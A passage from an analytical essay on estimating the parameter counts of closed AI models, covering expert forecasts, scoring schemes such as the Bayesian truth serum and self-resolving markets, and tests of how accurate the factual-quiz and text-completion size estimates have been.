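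When Thompson writes 2 trillion, he means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, but he doesn't give a probability that the true value is in that range. The range allows for an overestimate by a factor of 2 but an underestimate by a factor of only 1.5. He derives his token counts from the parameter count and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, so an error in the parameter count can carry over to the token count. If both are twice their true values, a compute estimate based on them will be four times too high.

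The best evidence for Thompson's estimates comes from xAI. In 2025 he estimated that Grok 3 and Grok 4 each had 3 trillion parameters, and that November Musk said both were based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. This is a good result, although a chief executive's statement is weaker evidence than a count of released weights. The two matches also amount to roughly one success, because Thompson gave Grok 4 the same size as Grok 3 after xAI described it as the same model with further training. Because he has private contacts, nobody else can tell whether he worked the figure out or heard it from someone. If he heard it, the match is little evidence that his estimates are accurate for companies where he has no source.

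Thompson gives an estimate a higher confidence grade when independent signals agree with it, and he counts Li's knowledge test as one such signal. He compared his figures with the first version of Li's paper, which Li has since revised:

| Model | Thompson | Li, first version | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 trillion | 5.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 3 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
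| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 2.0 trillion |

Thompson said the Opus figures matched, but they now differ by a factor of almost 4. He also cites Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters as agreeing with his own estimate for o1, although Erdil's was for GPT-4o.

### Combining estimates

Suppose five experts estimate that a closed model has 0.8, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 trillion parameters. The median is 2 trillion. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product, is 2.4 trillion. The ordinary average is 3.5 trillion because the highest estimate pulls it up. If the last expert mistypes 10 as 100, the median is still 2 trillion, but the geometric mean rises to 3.7 trillion and the ordinary average to 21.5 trillion. The median is therefore safer when some estimates may be mistakes, but the geometric mean uses more of the information when all of them are serious.

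Combining forecasts usually helps. In the tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The gain comes from individual errors that cancel. Let the error of expert *i* be a shared part *s* plus a personal part *e*:

$$\ln(\text{estimate}_i) = \ln(\text{truth}) + s + e_i$$

Averaging the logarithms of *n* estimates leaves an error with variance

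$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

where σₛ and σₑ are the typical sizes of the two parts. If each part is typically a factor of 2, one expert will typically be off by a factor of 2.7. With 25 experts, the typical error falls to a factor of 2.03, and no number of additional experts can bring it below 2.

A shared source causes this kind of error. Suppose eight of ten experts repeat a leaked figure of 4 trillion parameters, while one gets 1 trillion from a knowledge test and another gets 1.5 trillion from hardware. The median of the ten is 4 trillion. Counting the leak once leaves three estimates with a median of 1.5 trillion. That isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since the leak may be right, but it prevents the leak from determining the median just because many experts repeated it. This method requires experts to say where their numbers came from.

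### The Bayesian truth serum

Experts have little reason to think hard, or to risk an unpopular answer, if nobody will ever check what they say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. Forecasters estimating the size of a closed model may never get that feedback. For questions whose answers cannot be checked, economists and psychologists have designed payments that depend only on how a person's answers compare with other people's.

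In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each one. The score is

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

where *k* is the respondent's own answer, *x̄* the actual share choosing an answer, *y* the respondent's prediction of that share, and *ȳ* the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term, the information score, rewards answers that turn out more common than the panel predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions of the shares and is at most zero.

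Suppose 60% of a panel says that a model has more than 2 trillion parameters, but every respondent predicted that 45% would say so. Respondents who gave that answer get an information score of ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.29, and the rest get ln(0.40/0.55) = −0.32. Everyone also loses 0.05 on the second term because they all made the same wrong prediction.

Honest answers earn higher expected scores because people's opinions affect what they expect others to think. Suppose panellists initially consider it equally likely that 70% or 30% of the panel privately believes "above". A panellist who believes "above" should then give the 70% case a probability of 70%. She expects 58% of the panel to agree with her, while someone with the opposite belief expects only 42% to say "above". If everyone else answers honestly, her expected information score is 0.07 for saying "above" and −0.22 for saying "below".

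The argument holds only if the panel is large and its members share the same prior beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and expect one another to be honest. Members with different opinions must also draw different conclusions about the panel. Real experts meet these conditions only roughly.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists. They asked about questionable research practices and told one group that donations to charity would depend on their truth-serum scores. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive. The higher figure probably reflects more honest answers, though nobody knew the true rate.

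Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same comparison to choose between answers. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know it is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg gets more votes than predicted. Across questions with known answers, picking the "surprisingly popular" answer produced about a fifth fewer errors than picking the majority answer.

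### Reciprocal scoring

The truth serum is hard to explain to participants and works best on questions with a few fixed answers. In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a simpler method called reciprocal scoring. Two or more skilled groups forecast the same quantity without contact with each other, and each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to another group's median.

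A forecaster who thinks the other group is competent and trying to find the truth should expect its median to fall near the truth, so her best prediction of the median is her own best estimate. This doesn't hold if she knows something the other group doesn't, or thinks it has a particular bias. The groups must also be unable to coordinate on an easy answer such as 1 trillion parameters.

Karger and his co-authors first tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. People paid by this method did about as well as people paid for being right. In a second study, separate teams of superforecasters estimated how many deaths various Covid-19 policies would prevent. Nobody could observe the true effect of each policy, so agreement between the teams showed that the method gave consistent results but not that they were accurate.

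### Markets that settle themselves

Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen showed in 2023 that a market can in theory reward honest forecasts without ever learning the answer. Traders arrive one at a time, see the current probability and may change it. After each report, the market ends with some fixed probability. If the final probability is *q*, a trader who moved the forecast from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives

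$$q\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

Suppose a trader raises the probability that a model exceeds 2 trillion parameters from 50% to 70%, and the market ends at 80%. She receives 0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.17. She would have received 0.19 if she had moved the probability to 80%, and 0.15 if she had overshot to 90%.

This design guards against the last-minute manipulation possible in markets that settle at the closing price. Nobody knows when the market will end, and the last few traders, who have the most influence over the final probability, receive a flat fee, so they gain nothing by distorting it.

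The final probability can stand in for the truth because later traders have seen more evidence than earlier ones. This requires that traders share a starting belief, have private evidence that is independent given the true answer, and correctly infer the evidence behind each report. Srinivasan and his co-authors prove that under such assumptions honest reporting is an equilibrium, in which a trader could gain at most a very small amount by lying. The proof does not establish how real traders would behave.

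### A panel that has read the same leak

Suppose a closed model has 1.2 trillion parameters, but all 20 members of a panel have read and believed a false leak that it has 2.4 trillion.

With the truth serum, all 20 say "above 2 trillion" and predict that everyone else will too. The information score is ln(1/1), or zero, and the panel's answers are all honest but wrong. The method does better if some members know why the leak is false. If four of them answer "below" and the panel predicted on average that only 10% would, "below" scores ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 and "above" scores −0.12, so the surprisingly popular answer is correct. But if the leak is notorious and the panel predicted that 30% would answer "below", that answer scores −0.41, even though the four are right.

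Reciprocal scoring can make this problem worse. A member who has good evidence for 1.2 trillion, but expects the other group to repeat the leak, scores highest by answering 2.4 trillion. On the 2022 spending question, the superforecasters' and experts' medians for 2024 were within a factor of 1.7 of each other, so reciprocal scoring would have rewarded both groups quite well for forecasts that were probably too low by a factor of 3 or more.

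In a self-resolving market, the first trader moves the probability of "above" from 50% to 95%, and the rest leave it there. Suppose one trader knows the leak is false and lowers the probability to 20%. If later traders realise she must have evidence and keep it at 20%, she gains 1.91. If they assume she missed the news and put it back to 95%, she loses 1.34. She should therefore make the trade only if she thinks there is at least a 41% chance that the others will believe her.

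Under the right conditions, all three methods can reward someone for revealing evidence that others lack. But none can correct the leak if nobody on the panel has reason to doubt it.

### Settling questions by a standing panel

Forecasters have also proposed a permanent version of the resolution councils that Metaculus can appoint, to settle questions that no public source can answer. Forecasters would, for example, predict the council's best estimate of how much compute the largest training run used by the start of 2030, rather than the actual amount. The 2022 tournament had a version of this as a last resort. A permanent council would have time to develop a consistent method, and forecasters could study its earlier decisions.

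The council should say in advance when it will answer and what evidence it will accept. Its members should write down their estimates and sources before discussing them. This would let the council count a leak once even if every member cites it, and might have stopped the 2022 experts from moving towards the lower forecasts. Members who bet on the questions would have a conflict of interest. An engineer who knows the answer under a confidentiality agreement would also have to stay off the council, because its estimate could reveal the secret.

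The council could also build a track record, which no scheme based on agreement can provide. When a developer announces that it will release a model's weights, the council could estimate the parameter count before the release and compare its estimate with the real count afterwards. Twenty such tests would show whether its 90% intervals are far too narrow. The council would probably do somewhat better on these tests than on models whose weights stay private, because developers that release weights tend to publish more about their earlier models, which gives the experts more evidence.

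## How accurate the estimates have been

Some model sizes became known after someone had estimated them, which gives the existing methods a short track record. Some of these sizes come from released weights, and others only from a developer's statement or, for GPT-4, from leaks.

### Estimates made before the size came out

| Model | Estimate | Date | Method | Later figure | Basis of later figure | Fold error |
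|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6 trillion | July 2021 | Metaculus median | 1.8 trillion | Leaks | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 100 trillion | August 2021 | Remark by Andrew Feldman of Cerebras | 1.8 trillion | Leaks | 56 |
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion | 2025 | Thompson's judgement | 3 trillion | Statement by Musk | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 2025 | Thompson's judgement | 3 trillion | Statement by Musk | 1.0 |

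In 2021, Feldman and the Metaculus forecasters were predicting what OpenAI would build. If the leaks are right, an error of a factor of 2 is a good result for a forecast made 20 months before GPT-4's release. Thompson's two matches amount to roughly one success, and he may have had private information. None of the four cases cleanly tests whether someone can work out a closed model's size from public evidence.

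EleutherAI's 2021 estimates for OpenAI's Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci used only public evidence. But EleutherAI only had to choose among the eight sizes listed in the GPT-3 paper, and forecasters have no such list for today's closed models. Excluding the largest model, neighbouring GPT-3 sizes differ by less than a factor of 3, so picking the wrong neighbour would still have put the estimate within that factor of the true size.

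### Testing Li's intervals on models outside the fit

The factual quiz allows a larger test. Li treated the sizes of some models as unknown and left those models out of the fit, but their sizes are available elsewhere. In the table below, the estimates for GPT-4, MiMo v2 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 come from putting each model's reported accuracy into the published formula. Sizes are in trillions of total parameters.

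| Model | Estimate | 90% interval | Size given elsewhere | Basis | Fold error | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2.1 | 0.64–6.6 | 3 | Statement by Musk | 1.4 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | 0.62–6.3 | 3 | Statement by Musk | 1.5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.69 | 0.22–2.2 | 0.5 | Statement by Musk | 1.4 | Yes |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 0.45–4.6 | 1.02 | Released weights | 1.4 | Yes |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.61 | 0.19–1.9 | More than 1 | Statement by Alibaba | At least 1.6 | Probably |
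| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.19–2.0 | 1.8 | Leaks | 2.9 | Yes |
| MiMo v2 Pro | 0.30 | 0.09–0.95 | 1 | Secondary source | 3.4 | No |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.49 | 0.67 | Released weights | 4.4 | No |
| Hy3 Preview | 1.4 | 0.43–4.4 | 0.295 | Released weights | 4.7 | No |

Six of the nine sizes fall inside the 90% intervals, counting Qwen3 Max, although Alibaba's statement was about the preview version. If the intervals covered 90% of cases and the nine were independent, six or fewer would fall inside only about 5% of the time. Of the three models with released weights, whose sizes are the best documented, only one falls inside its interval.

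Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 1.02 trillion total parameters and 42 billion active ones. Tencent's download page for Hy3 preview, *Hy3 preview*, lists 295 billion total and 21 billion active, plus 3.8 billion in a module that predicts several tokens ahead. The final version of Hy3 has the same counts, which can be checked against its file size. Willison (2026) reports in *tencent/Hy3* that the full-sized download is 598 gigabytes, close to the 597.6 gigabytes that the combined 298.8 billion parameters would take up at two bytes each.

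The size of MiMo v2 Pro is less certain. The trillion-parameter figure comes from Nikolić, whose listed size for WizardLM-2 8x22B was too high. That figure is just above the estimated interval for MiMo v2 Pro, and a true count of 940 billion would fall inside it.

These tests were not blind, because Li could have looked up the models' sizes before publishing. The weights of both MiMo V2.5 models were available by 29 April, according to ProPakistani's *Xiaomi just made powerful AI open cheaper and 60% more efficient* (2026), and Tencent launched Hy3 Preview at about the same time. The revised paper came later, since it cites a web page accessed on 5 July. The large error on Hy3 Preview suggests that nobody adjusted the method to fit it.

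For GLM-5.2, the revised estimate is 1.0 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.3 trillion. Li lists GLM-5 at 744 billion and GLM-5.1 at 754 billion. If GLM-5.2 is about the same size, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 1.4, but models with similar version numbers can differ in size.

An interval that spans a factor of ten is also easy to hit. A guess of 1 trillion parameters for every model in the table, give or take the same factor of 3.2, would cover eight of the nine sizes, assuming Qwen3 Max has fewer than 3.2 trillion. It would narrowly miss Hy3 Preview. This comparison slightly understates the quiz's usefulness, because all nine models are large and the quiz can also tell a 7-billion-parameter model from a 70-billion one. But people mostly want to know the sizes of large closed models, and for the large models in the table, the quiz did no better than guessing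 1 trillion every time.

### How the misses arise

The estimate for Grok 4.20 depends on the reasoning setting and the version of the paper. The first version estimated 110 billion parameters with reasoning off and 540 billion with it on. The revised version estimates 689 billion with reasoning off, and the published formula gives about 460 billion with it on. Musk's figure of 500 billion is close to three of these estimates but 4.5 times the 110 billion estimate.

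Knowing who made a model doesn't help much in correcting its estimate. The quiz overestimates Tencent's Hy3 Preview by a factor of 4.7, but it puts Tencent's older Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters, at 4 or 6 billion, depending on the reasoning setting. Its estimate for MiMo v2.5 Pro is almost five times its estimate for MiMo v2 Pro, although both have about a trillion parameters if the listed size of the older model is right. The estimates for Claude Opus fall by a similar factor from version 4.6 to 4.8, so that drop could easily occur without any change in the model's size.

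The quiz can reverse the size order even of two models from the same company, although Li recommends it for relative rankings as well as rough sizes. With reasoning off, it estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 1.5 trillion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 181 billion. Their real totals are 284 billion and 1.6 trillion.

Li's leave-one-out test excluded models that refused too often or had lost recall in later training. The full results include 100 open-weight entries with known sizes, some of them the same model with reasoning on and off. For 14 of these entries, the estimate is off by more than the factor of 3.2 that the 90% interval allows. The largest error is for Nex-N1, a version of DeepSeek V3.1 that another developer trained further. It has 671 billion parameters, but the formula's estimate is 8 billion. An outsider can count a closed model's refusals, but cannot easily recognise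 lost recall without knowing the model's size.

(The revised paper's text names Nemotron-70B and Llama 4 Scout among the worst misses, at 490 and 18 billion parameters. The full results put them at 86 and 35 billion, which is what the formula gives for their scores. The text was probably left over from an earlier scoring rule.)

The estimates also tend to be too high for the best-scoring models:

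| Open-weight model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 77.3% | 2.2 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.8% | 1.5 trillion | 284 billion |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 74.4% | 1.4 trillion | 1.02 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | 74.2% | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Hy3 Preview | 74.1% | 1.4 trillion | 295 billion |
| GLM-5 | 73.7% | 1.3 trillion | 744 billion |

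These are all the open-weight models of known size that scored above 73%, and the quiz overestimates the size of every one, by a geometric mean factor of about 2.2. Some overestimation was inevitable among high scorers, because a model can score well by being large or by knowing an unusual amount for its size, and the formula attributes the whole score to size. The sample also has no models above 1.6 trillion parameters, so it leaves out very large models that might have been underestimated.

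We therefore can't just divide GPT-5.5's estimated 4.7 trillion parameters by 2.2. But an accuracy of about 74% is compatible with anything from 284 billion to a trillion parameters. Fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models makes both estimates slightly worse, giving Hy3 Preview about 1.5 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V3.1 about 130 billion.

Larger open-weight models now exist, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 2.4 trillion. The revised results include neither. If the line continues straight, Kimi K3 should score

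$$0.159 \log_{10}(2800) + 0.242 \approx 79\%$$

The 90% interval corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy in each direction, so any score from 71% to 87% would be consistent with the line. Kimi K3 could score no better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model a tenth of its size, and still count as a success for the method. A single result would therefore provide little evidence about the slope unless it fell well outside that range.

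### Two methods can agree and both be wrong

Li's quiz and Nikolić's text-completion test ask models for different things, so it is tempting to treat agreement between them as confirmation. Their results for open-weight models show why that can mislead:

| Model | Factual quiz | Text completion | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 35 billion | 37 billion | 109 billion |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 billion | 90 billion | 235 billion |
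| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 73 billion | 89 billion | 300 billion |

The text-completion figures are the curve's estimates before halving. The two tests used different versions of Qwen3 235B. For Llama 4 Scout, the two estimates differ by only 6%, but both are about a third of the true size. Someone who knew only these estimates could easily have concluded with high confidence that the model had 36 billion parameters.

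Nikolić doesn't claim that his curve gives exact sizes for mixture-of-experts models, but the errors on the two tests are related. The tests share 13 such models, ignoring differences in version or reasoning setting, and the logarithms of the errors have a correlation of about 0.57. A model that looks unusually small on one test therefore tends to look small on the other.

This reduces the benefit of combining the tests. If two methods each have a typical error of σ on the logarithmic scale and their errors have correlation ρ, the average of their estimates has a typical error of

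$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two methods are each typically off by a factor of 3, averaging their estimates would reduce the typical error to a factor of 2.2 when their errors are independent, but only to 2.6 when their errors have a correlation of 0.57.

The two tests share errors because both measure recall and convert it into size using open-weight models as reference points, several of which appear in both fits. Both tests underestimate the size of a model whose developer trained it on little text or later impaired its recall. If developers of closed models train on much more text per parameter than developers of open ones, both tests will overestimate the size of closed models. Agreement between the tests shows that the closed model's recall is about the same as that of a typical open model of the estimated size.

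The tests are not always wrong about the same models, however. The quiz put the two 405-billion-parameter Hermes models, retrained versions of Llama 3.1, at 22 and 58 billion, while the text-completion test came within a factor of 2 for both. Apparently the retraining affected their answers to obscure questions much more than their ability to continue famous texts. A method with a different source of error, such as one based on hardware and speed, would add more evidence than a second test of recall.

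### Comparing the methods on Claude Opus

Anthropic has not published the size of any Claude Opus model, so nobody outside can say which of these estimates is right:

| Evidence | Version | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Opus 4.6 | At least 433 billion total (866 billion before halving) |
| Factual quiz, reasoning off | Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion total (0.4–4.0 trillion) |
| Factual quiz, reasoning on | Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion total (0.5–5.1 trillion) |
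| Memory of Amazon's hardware | Opus 4 | 2–4 trillion total |
| Musk's remark | Not specified | 5 trillion |
| Thompson's judgement | Opus 4.6 | 5 trillion total |
| API price | Opus 4.6 | 46 trillion total (14–150 trillion) |
| Generation speed | Opus 4.5 | 78–155 billion active |

The price regression is the outlier, and Anthropic's profit margin could explain it. The other estimates in the table agree less than they appear to, because generation speed gives only the active parameters, which are compatible with a wide range of totals. Three open-weight models from April 2026 have very different ratios of total to active parameters: 14 for Hy3 Preview, 24 for MiMo v2.5 Pro and 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With these ratios, the speed estimate implies totals of 1.1–2.2 trillion, 1.9–3.8 trillion and 2.5–5.1 trillion parameters, respectively. The speed estimate is consistent with the quiz at the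 lowest ratio and with Musk's claim at the highest, so it cannot confirm either.

Musk's figure of 5 trillion parameters is just inside the quiz-based interval with reasoning on and just outside it with reasoning off. Thompson gives the same number, but he draws partly on rumours, so his estimate and Musk's may share a source. The figure in the first version of the quiz paper depended on a scoring rule that the author later dropped, so it does not add a third line of evidence.

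The quiz alone can't rule out that Opus 4.6 is fairly small, since Hy3 Preview has only 295 billion parameters and scores slightly better than Opus 4.6 without reasoning. The main evidence against a model that small is the text-completion lower bound of 433 billion, because such bounds have rarely been too high. A plausible range for Opus 4.6 is therefore roughly half a trillion to 5 trillion total parameters. The methods give little reason to strongly prefer any part of that range.

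### How much a few cases can prove

Suppose a method publishes 90% intervals for ten closed models, and when their sizes come out, at least nine are inside. That looks like excellent calibration. But if the intervals really cover only 70% of cases, the chance of such a result is still

$$10 \times 0.7^9 \times 0.3 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.15$$

A good method, with true 90% intervals, would have a 74% chance of this result. That is about five times the overconfident method's chance, so the result would raise a forecaster's belief in the good method from 50% to 83%. The overconfident method would have only about a 4% chance of at least 18 successes out of 20.

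The same caution applies to the quiz's six successes out of nine. Exactly six successes would be six times as likely if the intervals contained the true size 70% of the time as if they contained it 90% of the time. That is decent evidence that the intervals are too narrow, but the nine cases aren't independent. Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base model, two models are from Xiaomi, and three of the sizes rely on Musk's claims about his own products being accurate.

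The models with known sizes may also differ from those whose sizes remain secret. Most of the known ones are open-weight, and a developer that wants people to run its model on their own machines has a reason to limit its size. A developer selling access to a closed model can use as much hardware as its customers will pay for. Developers of closed models may disclose a size only when it looks impressive, as a trillion parameters did for Alibaba, or when the model is too old for the number to matter. Estimates could easily be less accurate for a current flagship than for the models with known sizes.

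Models also differ in how often they refuse rather than guess. On the three hardest tiers, Li finds that only about 11% of the Claude models' failures are wrong answers, and the rest are refusals. For Google's smaller Gemma models, 89–97% of failures are wrong answers. A method that works well on models that usually guess could still be badly wrong about Claude, and testing it on more models like Gemma would not reveal the problem.

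Metaculus has the same difficulty with numerical questions. Its forecasters made three sets of predictions about GPT-4 that didn't just repeat a leaked number. If Epoch's compute estimate and the leaked parameter count are right, the middle half of the forecasts contained the answer in two of the three cases. Well-calibrated forecasts would do at least that well 50% of the time, and forecasts whose middle half contained the answer in only 30% of cases would do so 22% of the time. All three questions also concern the same model, and Metaculus scored only one of them.

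Prieto's set of AI questions is much larger, but a question gets a clear answer only if the fact becomes public or the platform accepts a substitute. Good results on such questions would show that Metaculus forecasters understand AI progress, but would be weaker evidence of their accuracy on a parameter count that a company has kept secret.
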